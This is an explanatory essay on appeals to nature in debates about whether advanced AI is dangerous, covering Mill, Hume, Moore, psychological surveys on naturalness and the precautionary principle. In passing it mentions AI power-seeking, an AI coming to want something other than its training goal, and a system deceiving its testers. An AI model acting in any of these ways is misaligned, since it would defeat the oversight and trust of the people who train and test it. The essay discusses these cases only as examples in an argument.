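# Appeals to naturalness in arguments about whether advanced AI is dangerous

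## What it means to argue from nature

An appeal to nature is an argument that draws a conclusion about what is good, safe or likely from what is natural or evolved. People on both sides of the debate about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous use such arguments, and they often start from the same theory and end far apart. Two examples:

- Animals compete for power because their ancestors had to compete in order to leave offspring; AI has no such ancestors, so it will not seek power.
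- Natural selection shaped humans to spread their genes, and humans invented contraception; so an AI trained towards a goal may end up wanting something else.

People offer the argument about ancestors as reassurance and the one about contraception as a warning.

In his 1874 essay *On Nature*, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill traced the habit of arguing from nature back to the Stoics and Epicureans, who disagreed about most things but felt equally bound to show that their rules of conduct came from nature. Roman jurists adopted the idea as "natural law", and Rousseau later revived it. Mill thought that people who appealed to the order of nature as God's work seldom persuaded anyone, though they greatly comforted those who already approved of the thing in question.

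### Five senses of "natural"

Much of the trouble starts with the word "nature", which has several meanings. Mill found two principal ones. In the wide sense, nature is everything that happens and the powers that make it happen, so a ship is as natural as an uprooted tree because both float by the same laws. In the narrow sense, nature is only what happens without people's intentional agency, which excludes the ship but not the tree. The Scottish philosopher David Hume had earlier contrasted the natural with the miraculous, the unusual and the artificial in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40; Hume Texts Online), and complained that no word was more "ambiguous and equivocal".

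The fullest modern classification comes from debates about cloning, genetically modified crops and conservation. In *Dimensions of Naturalness*, Siipi (2008) found that people may call a thing natural because of its history, its present properties, or its relation to somebody. A thing can be natural in one of these ways and unnatural in another. A perfectly restored ecosystem has an unnatural history, because people rebuilt it, but its properties match those of the original. A two-headed calf has a wholly natural history but still strikes people as unnatural. A cow engineered to produce medicine in its milk is unnatural in all three ways.

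For arguments about AI, five senses matter most:

- **Not supernatural.** Whatever happens under the laws of nature is natural. Computers qualify, and so do poisons and murders.
- **Not artificial.** A thing is natural if it came about without people, or without certain kinds of human activity. Siipi points out that hardly anything on Earth passes the strict test, since pollution reaches everywhere, so many writers treat this sense as a matter of degree.
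- **Usual.** A thing is natural if it is common, or if people are used to it. Hume saw that this standard shifts with the number of examples a person happens to have met.
- **Evolved.** A trait is natural if natural selection produced it. Some writers extend this to behaviour and call an action natural when it comes from genes and unnatural when it comes from culture. Siipi objects that every action has both sources, so here too there can only be degrees.
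- **Fitting a thing's function.** A natural heart, in this sense, is one that pumps blood as a heart should. A condition can be very common and still be a malfunction, as tooth decay is.

The insulin that drug companies produce in modified bacteria is natural in some senses but not in others. It obeys the laws of physics, has the structure that evolved in the human pancreas, and restores a normal function of the body. But it is artificial, and most people never inject it.

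An argument from nature goes wrong when "natural" changes meaning partway through. Suppose someone argues that an eye clouded by a cataract is a natural eye, and that a natural eye sees well, so an eye clouded by a cataract sees well. The first premise is true if "natural" means "not artificial", because cataracts form without anyone's help. The second is true if "natural" means "fitting its function". No single meaning makes both premises true. The switch is easy to notice here because the conclusion is absurd, but it is harder to see when readers already like the conclusion or when nobody has a settled view of the subject. Moldovan (2018) goes further and argues that the main defect in many appeals to nature is that "natural" has no determinate meaning, which leaves no definite premise to dispute.

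Siipi draws the practical rule that the moral relevance of each sense of unnaturalness has to be shown separately, because the fact that one sense matters morally doesn't imply that another does.

### Is, ought and good

Mill rejected the advice to follow nature in both of the senses he distinguished. If nature is everything that happens, nobody can do anything else, and a person who swallows poison obeys the laws of nature as much as one who swallows food. If nature is what happens without human intervention, following it would mean giving up ploughing, building and wearing clothes. It would also mean acting with great cruelty, since nature kills everything that lives, often slowly. Anyone who excuses one act because nature does the same has to explain why the excuse does not cover everything else nature does.

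John Stuart Mill still considered it sound advice to study nature. Someone crossing a narrow bridge with no parapet, for example, does well to pay attention to the laws of balance. Knowing those laws helps the walker get across, but the walker still has to decide whether crossing is worthwhile.

Two well-known philosophical points resemble Mill's and are often confused with it. One is Hume's. He noticed that writers on morals move from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be, without explaining how an "ought" can follow from an "is". An argument about what someone should do is valid only if it includes at least one premise about what is worth wanting. Curry (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, gives the example that the Number 4 train in New York goes to Grand Central Station, but you can't conclude that you ought to take it unless you want to get there. Curry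 also discusses the biologist E. O. Wilson, who argued that because our genes come from a common pool and will return to it, we ought not to imperil the pool. The philosopher Peter Singer replied that this is invalid, and Curry agrees. Wilson would have to add, and defend, the premise that the long-term survival of our genes is something to protect.

In *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) used the name "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of supposing that "good" simply means some other property, such as being pleasant or highly evolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) sets out his main argument, known as the open-question argument, step by step. If "good" meant "pleasant", then "pleasure is good" would be as empty as "pleasure is pleasure". But people can and do dispute that pleasure is good, so "good" does not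 mean "pleasant". The same test works on any other proposed definition.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers are far from a consensus on how much this proves. The best-known objection is that "water" and "H₂O" are different concepts that refer to the same substance, and it took experiments to connect them. Goodness could similarly be a natural property even though the word "good" does not mean that property. Moore's defenders answer that to be water is to be whatever stuff explains the behaviour of lakes and rivers, which leaves chemistry to discover what that stuff is, whereas goodness leaves nothing similar to discover.

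The appeal to nature is a cruder fallacy than either of these. Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Nature* gives its basic form as "N is natural. Therefore, N is right or good", with a matching version for the unnatural. Adding the missing premise makes the argument valid: everything natural is good, hemlock is natural, and therefore hemlock is good. This version no longer jumps Hume's gap, and it need not commit Moore's error because it doesn't define "good". It fails because the added premise is false. The other two errors can also occur without an appeal to nature. A philosopher who defines "good" as "pleasant" commits Moore's fallacy without praising nature, and someone who says "the law forbids it, so you ought not to do it" moves from "is" to "ought" without mentioning nature.

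Hume rejected the premise because none of his three senses of "natural" distinguishes virtue from vice. Neither is miraculous, both consist of deliberate acts, and heroic virtue is about as rare as brutal barbarity. Moore added that if health just means an organism's normal state, it is an open question whether health is always good, because the excellence of Socrates or Shakespeare was far from normal.

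Curry counted eight mistakes that writers call "the naturalistic fallacy". They include the ones Hume and Moore described, the inference that something is good because it is natural, and the idea that people should push in whatever direction evolution is going. All eight concern values, so none applies to an argument whose conclusion is a prediction. Moore himself allowed that the theory of evolution may help people find out what they can attain and by what means. In arguments about AI, "it will not seek power" and "it may end up wanting something else" are both predictions. They may be mistaken, but not because they commit the naturalistic fallacy.

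### Four forms of appeal to nature

It therefore helps to sort appeals to nature by their conclusions and premises. The ones people make about AI take four forms.

| Form | How it runs | An example about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value argument | It is natural, so it is good; or it is unnatural, so it is bad. | Machine minds are the next step in evolution, so we should welcome them. |
| Track-record argument | It has lasted a long time, so it is probably safe or hard to improve on. | Human minds have come through a very long test and artificial ones have not, so we should trust artificial ones less. |
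| Process analogy | The process that makes AI resembles evolution, or differs from it, so its products will too. | AI did not evolve, so it will not seek power. |
| Balance argument | Evolved rivals hold each other in check, so other rivals will. | No species has overrun the Earth, so no AI will. |

In real debates, people mix these forms. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, found in 2015 that people use "natural" in five ways when they argue about science and medicine. It named one of these the "wisdom of nature", the idea that nature has found the best ways of doing things and that people should not tamper with them. The claim that nature has found the best ways is a track-record argument, which evidence could support or weaken, but the ban on tampering is a verdict and needs a premise about value. The evolutionary optimality challenge expresses the same idea as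 a question: "if this change is an improvement, why have we not already evolved it?"

A process analogy can rest on similarity or on difference. The contraception argument depends on training resembling natural selection in the respect that matters, while the argument about ancestors depends on AI lacking something that evolved animals have. A balance argument requires that the rivals relate to each other roughly as competing organisms do, and depends less on how they came to exist.

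### When a fact about nature is evidence

Track-record arguments, process analogies and balance arguments all put forward a fact about nature as evidence for a claim about something else. A fact is evidence for a claim only if the fact is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

likelihood ratio = P(fact, if the claim is true) ÷ P(fact, if the claim is false)

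Here P stands for probability. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves everything where it was. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by the ratio:

odds after learning the fact = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a walker finds a wild plant and wonders whether it is safe to eat. In this example, with invented numbers, one in five wild plants in the region is safe, so the odds that it is safe start at 1 to 4. The walker then learns that local people have eaten this plant for generations. Suppose they have eaten 30 per cent of the safe plants for that long, since the others taste bad or are too small to be worth picking, and only 1 per cent of the poisonous ones. The likelihood ratio is 30, so the odds become 30 to 4, and the probability that the plant is safe rises from 20 per cent to about 88 per cent.

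Now suppose the walker had learned only that the plant grows wild. Every plant in the example does, including the poisonous ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20 per cent. "It is natural" and "people have eaten it for centuries" sound similar, but the likelihood ratio for the second is thirty times as large.

A history of eating a plant is evidence that it is safe because people who tried a poisonous plant fell ill, and the others stopped picking it. This filter works on harm that comes quickly and has an obvious cause. If the walker is worried about a cancer that appears after thirty years, the villagers might never have connected it with the plant. Suppose that nine in ten of the plants that cause no quick illness are also free of slow harm, and that people eat 30 per cent of those and 25 per cent of the slowly harmful ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2,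 and learning that the villagers eat the plant raises the probability that it is free of slow harm from 90 per cent to only about 92. Centuries of meals are therefore strong evidence about quick illness but nearly worthless as evidence about slow harm. They are also weak evidence about a concentrated extract of the plant, which nobody in the village has ever swallowed.

Nobody has figures this neat for AI, but the ratio is still useful, mainly because of its denominator. People who argue from nature usually explain why the fact they cite is what one would expect if they were right, but they much less often say how surprising that fact would be if they were wrong.

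### Natural selection without biology

Many of the arguments about AI depend on what natural selection does, and so on when it happens. Natural selection is change in a population because inherited variants differ in how many copies they leave. Three conditions have to hold:

1. **Variation:** the members of the population differ from one another.
2. **Inheritance:** copies tend to share the features of whatever they are copies of.
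3. **Difference in reproduction:** some of those inherited features affect how many copies a member leaves.

If all members are identical, there is nothing to select among. If copies do not resemble their originals, an advantage disappears with the member that had it. And if the features do not affect copying, the mix may still change by chance, but it has no tendency to change in any particular direction.

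When all three hold, the result is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of the population that carries variant A. Each A leaves *a* copies per round, and each of the others leaves *b*. After one round the share of A is

*p*′ = *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose A starts at 1 per cent of the population and leaves just 10 per cent more copies than the rest each round. If the advantage lasts and chance does not wipe A out early, A reaches half the population after about 48 rounds and 99 per cent after about 96.

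Nothing in the formula refers to genes, cells, or being alive. Chain letters satisfy the conditions. People copy them, slips and improvements change the wording, and the next copyist reproduces the changes. If a letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain is copied more often than a polite one, threatening letters will come to make up most of those in circulation. This can happen without any single author planning it and without the letters wanting anything. The conditions also leave open what determines which variants reproduce. It can be frost or predators, or it can be a farmer, in which case the process is domestication.

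Natural selection also doesn't imply that the survivors are better. Moore warned his readers that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of the fittest to survive. If the Earth slowly cooled, he wrote, a species that we think infinitely lower than ourselves might outlast us, and Darwin's theory would explain that outcome equally well. He took the theory to state a law of the kind "given certain conditions, certain results will always happen", and the rise of humans from simpler animals to be a single historical event that happened because conditions suited it. So the theory alone can't predict what will happen in a particular case. A prediction also needs evidence that the conditions hold there and an account of which variants would leave more copies.

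## The objection that advanced AI is unnatural

The simplest appeal to nature about AI is that building minds is dangerous because it is unnatural, or a way of "playing God". The idea is older than computers. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, a young scientist brings a creature to life and it turns on him, and many readers have taken the novel as a warning against that sort of ambition.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, came close to this view in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He called some computing projects obscene, and wrote that merely contemplating them "ought to give rise to feelings of disgust in every civilized person". His examples included connecting an animal's brain to a computer and giving a computer work that calls for respect, understanding and love between people. His objection did not depend on how well the machines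 worked.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a March 2023 open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, mostly argues differently. It says developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". This objection is that AI is untested, and good enough tests would answer it. But the letter also asks whether anyone should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, which no test can settle. People often hold both objections at once, and a good way to find out which one they are relying on is to ask what they would think if the technology turned out to be safe. Psychologists have asked thousands of people questions of this kind, at first mostly about food.

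### Identical products with different histories

Rozin (2006), in *Naturalness judgments by lay Americans*, asked 196 adults, most of them waiting for trains in Philadelphia, to rate water or tomato paste on scales from 0 to 100. Spring water containing a trace of minerals scored 96.4 for naturalness. When respondents imagined a processing plant removing the minerals, the score fell to 69.6. When they then imagined the plant putting the same minerals back, making the water identical to the original, the score was 67.5. Across four such sequences, the restored product scored about 20 to 31 points below the original for naturalness and 5 to 16 points below it for acceptability.

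Americans usually say they prefer natural things for practical reasons, such as health. Yet when Rozin and his collaborators told people that a natural and an artificial product were chemically identical, most of the preference remained. In a later paper, *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature*, Rozin, Chen and colleagues (2024) again found that many people preferred the natural one of two identical products. Participants also rated some natural products above artificial ones that were in fact better. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes some of the public's fear of new technology to a similar belief that nature is benevolent.

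Some of this preference may be reasonable suspicion. Respondents might doubt that a factory can remove minerals and replace them without leaving anything else behind, and a thing's history is a fair guide to its contents when nobody can inspect them. This defence partly applies to AI, because nobody can yet look inside a large model and list everything it will do. But a thing's history is evidence of danger only if things with that kind of history are usually harmful.

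People seem to judge naturalness more by how something was made than by how much it was changed. Rozin reports that people rate a cocker spaniel as only slightly less natural than a wolf, whereas inserting a single gene greatly lowers their ratings, even though breeding changed the animal far more. If they judge AI the same way, a harmless program and a lethal one will seem equally unnatural when engineers built both by the same method.

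### Opposition whatever the consequences

*Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports a 2013 survey of Americans about genetically engineering plants and animals. The researchers recruited 1,022 people, dropped those who failed attention checks or contradicted themselves, and classified the remaining 803. Of these, 515 (64 per cent) opposed the practice. The researchers called 366 of the opponents absolutists because they agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Absolutists made up 71 per cent of the opponents and 46 per cent of everyone classified.

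Respondents also read short scenes, such as one about a woman eating tomatoes that scientists had modified to stay fresh longer, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. But people can also be absolutely opposed to things that do not seem unnatural. When the researchers asked about fishing methods that kill dolphins, 72 per cent of respondents were absolutists, and their main emotion was anger.

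Gray and Schein replied in *No Absolutism Here* (2016) that the survey contained no evidence of real absolutism. In their reanalysis, perceived harm accounted for thirty times as much of the variation in absolutists' moral judgements as disgust did. Many opponents believe these foods cause cancer and other diseases, and they have to set that belief aside to answer a question about a version with minor risks. The original team, Inbar, Scott and Rozin, rejected both the theory and the statistics in *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*. They then surveyed 1,599 people in three countries for *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*. Among opponents, 93 per cent in France and 87 per cent in Germany said they would want a ban regardless of risks and benefits. The larger numbers don't settle the dispute, because the new respondents also had to set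 aside their beliefs about harm.

Inbar later studied the same question about AI with Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and others. For *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, they surveyed representative samples of Americans about uses such as AI-generated art, companions and legal tools. Depending on the use, between 6 and 44 per cent of respondents opposed it, and most opponents gave absolute answers. One of the researchers wrote in a summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) that most opponents would not change their views even if AI proved safe and beneficial.

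The team also recruited some of the same people again, 75 and 573 days later, for a task in which using AI was to their advantage. People whose earlier moral opposition was one standard deviation higher used AI 42 per cent less, which makes it harder to dismiss the survey answers as hypothetical. The team also found that people with moral objections usually defended them in practical terms, so someone who talks about danger may have a different motive, but that doesn't make the danger any less real. And a person who would ban AI art whatever the consequences might still treat the loss of control over a very capable system as an ordinary question of fact.

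### Does "unnatural" mean "risky"?

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked people directly whether things done with AI or to it were unnatural. They showed each of 589 Americans twelve descriptions from a list of 100 things people might do. Participants ticked which of five qualities applied to each one (risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, reduces accountability), then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

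Unnaturalness mattered a great deal to acceptability. For uses by organisations, the statistical model predicted that an application everyone called unnatural would score 2.6 points lower than one nobody did, if the other four qualities were the same. The same comparison for risk gave a difference of 1.6 points. Unnaturalness and risk were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.18 across the 100 items, which means they shared about 3 per cent of their variation.

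| What people might do | Called it risky | Called it unnatural | Acceptability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let an AI decide about launching nuclear weapons | 94% | 62% | 1.31 |
| Force an AI to work beyond its safety parameters | 93% | 42% | 1.61 |
| Require employees to treat AI systems with courtesy | 6% | 65% | 4.45 |

About as many people called it unnatural to require politeness toward AI as to let an AI decide on nuclear war. Only around 70 people rated each item, so the three-point difference is not meaningful, but the gap in perceived risk is enormous. The public may be wrong about these risks. Still, if people's sense that something is unnatural is barely related to their own sense of danger, it is unlikely to be a good way to detect dangers they have missed. Eriksson and colleagues did not ask whether participants would change their minds if an application proved safe, so their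 data can't show whether the people who call AI unnatural are also the absolute opponents.

### Playing God and the effect of novelty

*Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (Waytz and Young, 2019) reports seven studies on the related complaint of playing God, defined as taking on the role of a higher power to intervene in natural or human affairs. In the first study, 82 people rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as human cloning, involved playing God, and another 82 rated how morally acceptable each one was. The second group tended to find a procedure less acceptable the more the first group thought it involved playing God, with a correlation of −0.50. Belief in God and religiosity did not explain the pattern.

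Two later experiments bear more directly on danger. Waytz and Young described to 494 people an established medical procedure with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. Participants rated the new one as more of a case of playing God (3.36 against 3.09 on a seven-point scale) and as less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26). These differences are small, but they favor the procedure described as riskier. Participants might reasonably have suspected that the new procedure had undiscovered risks, but general caution about anything new doesn't explain the result. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 903 people and gave half of them old and new ways of sentencing drug offenders instead, novelty made no difference to ratings of playing God, and people found the new sentencing practice more acceptable.

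Familiarity also weakened the objection. In the last study, Waytz and Young asked some participants to write about a time when they or someone they knew had played God, and others to write about making a meal. The first group then rated the 19 scientific procedures slightly more acceptable (about 4.05 versus 3.82), although they had learned nothing new about the procedures' safety.

### Kass and the wisdom of repugnance

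The best-known defence of this kind of feeling comes from the American bioethicist Leon Kass, who argued for a ban on human cloning in his 1997 essay *The Wisdom of Repugnance*. Kass granted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he thought that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". He asked whether anyone can fully justify the horror people feel at incest between father and daughter, even with consent, or at eating human flesh. Most people can't, but they don't trust their horror any less. Kass concluded that anyone who wants to dismiss a widespread repugnance should have to show that it is mere timidity or superstition.

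But Kass picked cases in which disgust and considered judgement agree. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), pointed to the disgust that majorities have felt towards Jews, women and gay men. Anyone who wants to trust disgust at cannibalism but not disgust at gay sex needs another standard to tell them apart, and could apply that standard directly to cloning or AI.

Disgust at rotting meat is a decent guide to danger because rotting meat has made people and their ancestors ill for a very long time. Human ancestors never encountered artificial minds, so no similar history could have shaped disgust to distinguish safe ones from unsafe ones.

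The feeling that a new technology is unnatural has often followed its novelty more closely than its harm. According to Orbiter's *Halting Progress or Being Moral?*, critics denounced the 1978 birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. Bracanović (2026), in *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, recalls ethicists who condemned a couple for conceiving a child whose bone marrow could save their dying daughter, a practice that has since become fairly uncontroversial. He notes that alarm about early portable cameras as a threat to privacy also faded. He suspects that AI ethicists are making the same mistake, but concedes that nobody has studied whether they are prone to the biases he describes.

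Fading alarm is poor evidence of safety, though. People got used to cigarettes and leaded petrol while both were killing them. If disgust rises with novelty and falls with habit, then neither its presence nor its absence is much evidence about whether something is dangerous. A defender of Kass could answer that new things really are less tested, so disgust at novelty is a useful warning. That may be so, but then "this is untested" describes the concern more exactly than "this is unnatural", and it suggests testing as a remedy.

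### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check whether an objection to change comes from a mere preference for how things are. They published it in 2006 as *The Reversal Test*, with human intelligence as their main example. It applies to anything that can go up or down:

1. Take a proposed change that someone thinks would make things worse overall, such as raising human intelligence.
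2. Consider a change to the same quantity in the opposite direction, such as lowering it.
3. If the person thinks that both would be bad, ask why the present level should be better than those on either side of it.
4. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias, which is a preference for a state of affairs merely because it is the current one.

The reasoning is that a quantity could take many values, so it would be a coincidence if the current one were the best. The test is a way of asking the objector for a reason, and it doesn't prove that the change is good.

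Suppose someone opposes building more capable AI because it is unnatural. Would they also make existing AI less capable, so that it translated worse and missed more tumours on scans? If they say yes, their position is consistent, though they still have to defend wanting less AI. If they say no, they need to explain why today's level is the right one. The level of AI, unlike that of human intelligence, keeps changing. An objector who thought in 2020 that AI had gone far enough, and who now thinks the same of the much stronger systems of 2026, seems to favour whatever level currently exists.

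Bostrom and Ord discuss several good answers to the third step. One is that schools, courts and employers would have to adapt to more capable AI, and the burden of adapting could outweigh a modest gain, although that burden is temporary and the benefit may last for generations. Another is risk. Going back to weaker AI would mean giving up known benefits and returning to conditions that people have already lived through, while going forward would bring conditions that nobody has experienced, possibly with no way back. A person can therefore oppose both changes without believing that today's level is ideal. They might say "not yet" and name the tests that would change their mind. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty covers unexpectedly good outcomes as well as bad ones, so the objector also has to show that the bad ones are likely or severe enough to decide the matter.

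To deal with transition costs, they added a second test. They imagine that a pollutant in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors offset it with a treatment that raises intelligence permanently. Years later the pollutant is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before unless someone intervenes. A person who thinks no one should intervene can hardly believe that higher intelligence is bad in itself.

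The same thought experiment works for AI. Suppose a hardware fault is about to degrade the world's AI systems, so engineers improve the software to compensate. The fault then clears up by itself, which will leave the systems more capable than ever. An objector might still want to hold them back because nobody has tested systems at that level, which is a serious reason but does not depend on AI being unnatural.

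### What unease is evidence of

Whether unease about AI is evidence of danger depends on how often people feel the same unease about things that turn out to be harmless. People have felt it about in vitro fertilisation, and about genetically modified food, which the main scientific bodies consider no riskier to eat than conventional food. Suppose, using invented figures, that people feel uneasy about nine in ten dangerous technologies and eight in ten safe ones. The likelihood ratio would be 1.125, so learning that a technology makes people uneasy would raise a 20 per cent chance that it is dangerous to about 22 per cent. The unease of someone who has watched a particular system deceive its testers deserves far more weight, but the extra weight comes from what that person saw.

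The feeling that advanced AI is unnatural is much better evidence about what people value than about whether AI is dangerous. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, 97 per cent of those asked called a romantic relationship with an AI robot unnatural. Many of them may want love to be between people, and a safety test has no bearing on that. Philosophers have made careful objections of this type. Simons (2022) explains in *Playing God* that Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel oppose genetic engineering less for its possible effects on health than for its threat to values such as autonomy and humility. Someone could oppose the creation of artificial minds on the same grounds and ask a legislature to give those values weight. They would have to defend the values to people who don't share them, and they would need separate evidence to claim that the machines are likely to do harm.

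## Nature and the precautionary principle

Many people who worry that advanced AI is untested turn to the precautionary principle to decide what to do until it has been tested. Environmental lawyers developed the principle for activities whose harm nobody had yet proved. Critics think people find it persuasive partly because they believe nature is safe. Some defenders reply that they rely instead on nature's very long record of survival.

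### The weak and strong versions

In the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* of 1992, governments agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. This is the weak version of the precautionary principle, under which a government can still approve a new chemical before anyone has proved it safe.

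The best-known strong version of the principle is the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, which came out of a 1998 meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists in Wisconsin and is published by the Science and Environmental Health Network. The statement calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious or irreversible, and does not limit them to cost-effective measures. It also says that whoever proposes an activity should have to show that it is safe, rather than the public having to show that it is harmful.

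Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide and the studies of its effects are inconclusive. Under the weak version, a regulator may restrict the pesticide if it can do so at reasonable cost. Under the strong version, the company has to show that the pesticide is safe before selling it. How strict this requirement is depends on what evidence of safety is sufficient, which the Wingspread participants did not specify.

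### Sunstein's charge of paralysis

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), called the weak version a truism, though a useful one, because companies and voters sometimes demand certainty before they act. He took the strong version to require regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objected that this rule "leads in no direction at all", because regulation also creates risks. Other critics complained instead that it leads to bad decisions.

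A person who has to avoid every possible risk can't choose either option when both carry risks. If a country bans nuclear power, it may burn more coal. If it tests new medicines for longer, it protects some patients from side effects while others die waiting. American regulators tried to ban asbestos, but manufacturers would have switched to substitutes, some of which also cause cancer.

In Sunstein's example, a proposal to cut the legal limit for arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10 would have cost more than $200 million a year. Estimates of the lives it would save ranged from 5 to 112 a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the expense would close some local water systems and drive people to private wells containing even more arsenic. Researchers also dispute whether expensive regulation kills people by making them poorer. One estimate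 is a death for every $7.25 million spent, which would mean about 28 deaths a year from this rule. Keeping the old limit might therefore lead to 112 deaths a year, while changing it might cause 28 and prevent only 5. A regulator could try to work out which outcome is more likely, but that would be the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits that the strong principle was supposed to replace.

Defenders of the Wingspread version could reply that it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, and a regulator who says no isn't obviously proposing one. But then they have to explain why harms from a new activity should count for more than harms from the present situation, since a patient who dies for lack of a drug loses as much as one the drug kills.

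### Belief in a benevolent nature

If the strong principle rules out everything, why do so many people think it tells them what to do? Sunstein's answer is that they look at only some of the risks. In *Behind the Precautionary Principle* (2005), he attributes this to five habits of mind:

- Loss aversion makes people dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. Harm from a modified crop would be a loss, while the meals that the crop might have provided are only a gain they never had.
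- The availability heuristic leads people to judge a risk by how easily they can think of examples. They buy earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, and then fewer buy it as the memory fades.
- Probability neglect means concentrating on the worst outcome and forgetting how unlikely it is.
- System neglect means looking at one danger and missing what happens elsewhere when people act on it, such as the extra coal that replaces nuclear power.
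- Belief in the benevolence of nature makes people suspect that danger comes mainly from human interference.

Belief in a benevolent nature can turn the precautionary principle from a rule about evidence into an appeal to nature. If regulators assume that things are safe as long as nobody disturbs them, they need to consider only the risks of change, and the principle's implications appear clear. It then supports restricting pesticides, for example, but doesn't apply to the poisons that plants make.

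Sunstein gives several reasons to doubt the assumption. Sunlight causes skin cancer. One estimate attributed 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England to ionising radiation, only 25 of them from human sources. Most of the public believes that natural chemicals are, as a rule, less harmful than man-made ones, but 85 per cent of toxicologists surveyed disagreed. Sunstein also mentions tobacco, which kills 400,000 Americans a year, though that example is weaker because factories turn the plant into cigarettes. His suggestion that organic food may be riskier than conventional food is weaker still, because it comes from an author whose data, as Sunstein acknowledges, other researchers have challenged.

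The examples show that natural things can be very dangerous, but not that new things are as safe as natural ones. Natural radiation kills more people than artificial radiation largely because everyone is exposed to it all the time, so its higher death toll is no reason to worry less about a leaking reactor.

Sunstein also considers the more careful idea that sudden, large changes are especially dangerous because they disrupt complicated systems. He thinks this may well be reasonable, but it doesn't separate nature from human activity, because earthquakes and floods are natural and sudden, and many human changes are slow. On this view, the speed and size of a change would be the warning sign, whether or not the change was natural.

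### Planning for the worst case

In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), Sunstein still proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. He suggested that regulators facing such risks might do best to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot. Option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, maximin favors B, and most people would agree. If you knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might prefer A.

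Gardiner would use maximin only under three conditions he took from the political philosopher John Rawls: there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the decision-maker cares little about the gains given up to avoid it. He adds that the threat has to be realistic, since otherwise the rule would apply to any invented disaster. Sunstein thinks the condition about gains is too strict for real policy, because preventing a catastrophe usually costs a lot. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by ruling it out. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, though attractive under certain conditions.

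The anti-catastrophe principle doesn't assume that nature is safe, since the worst case could be a natural event such as an asteroid impact. The principle can still lead to paralysis if every option might end in catastrophe, but that situation is much rarer than one in which every option carries some risk.

### Ruin and nature's long record

The risk theorist Nassim Taleb and four colleagues defend a strong precautionary principle, but only for activities whose harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014), they argue that the people proposing such an activity should bear the burden of proof. Ruin is a loss that allows no recovery. A gambler who loses everything is ruined because he has nothing left to bet. For humanity, ruin would be extinction.

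Small risks of ruin add up when people take them repeatedly. If each trial carries a probability *p* of ruin, and the trials are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is

P(survive *n* trials) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each trial carries a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin, a society has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 trials, about 37 per cent for 1,000, and less than 1 per cent for 5,000. Each trial looks acceptable on its own, so a society that judges them one at a time could approve all of them. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

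This conclusion holds only if the risk per trial doesn't shrink quickly. If a society learns from each trial and halves the risk every time, starting from 0.1 per cent, its chance of surviving an unlimited number of trials is about 99.8 per cent. A 0.1 per cent risk that people take only once stays at 0.1 per cent. The arithmetic is a good argument for watching the total risk, but it doesn't show how large *p* is for a particular technology or whether *p* is above zero at all.

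Taleb and colleagues limit the principle according to how far harm can spread. Someone who crosses the road carelessly may die, but everyone else won't die as a result. Vaccines fall outside the principle for the same reason, and so do small amounts of nuclear power, because even a serious accident has a limited reach. Those activities call for ordinary risk management. They think the principle does apply to genetically modified crops, because the plants can cross-breed with wild relatives and farmers grow them over enormous areas. By 2014, modified varieties made up almost 90 per cent of American corn.

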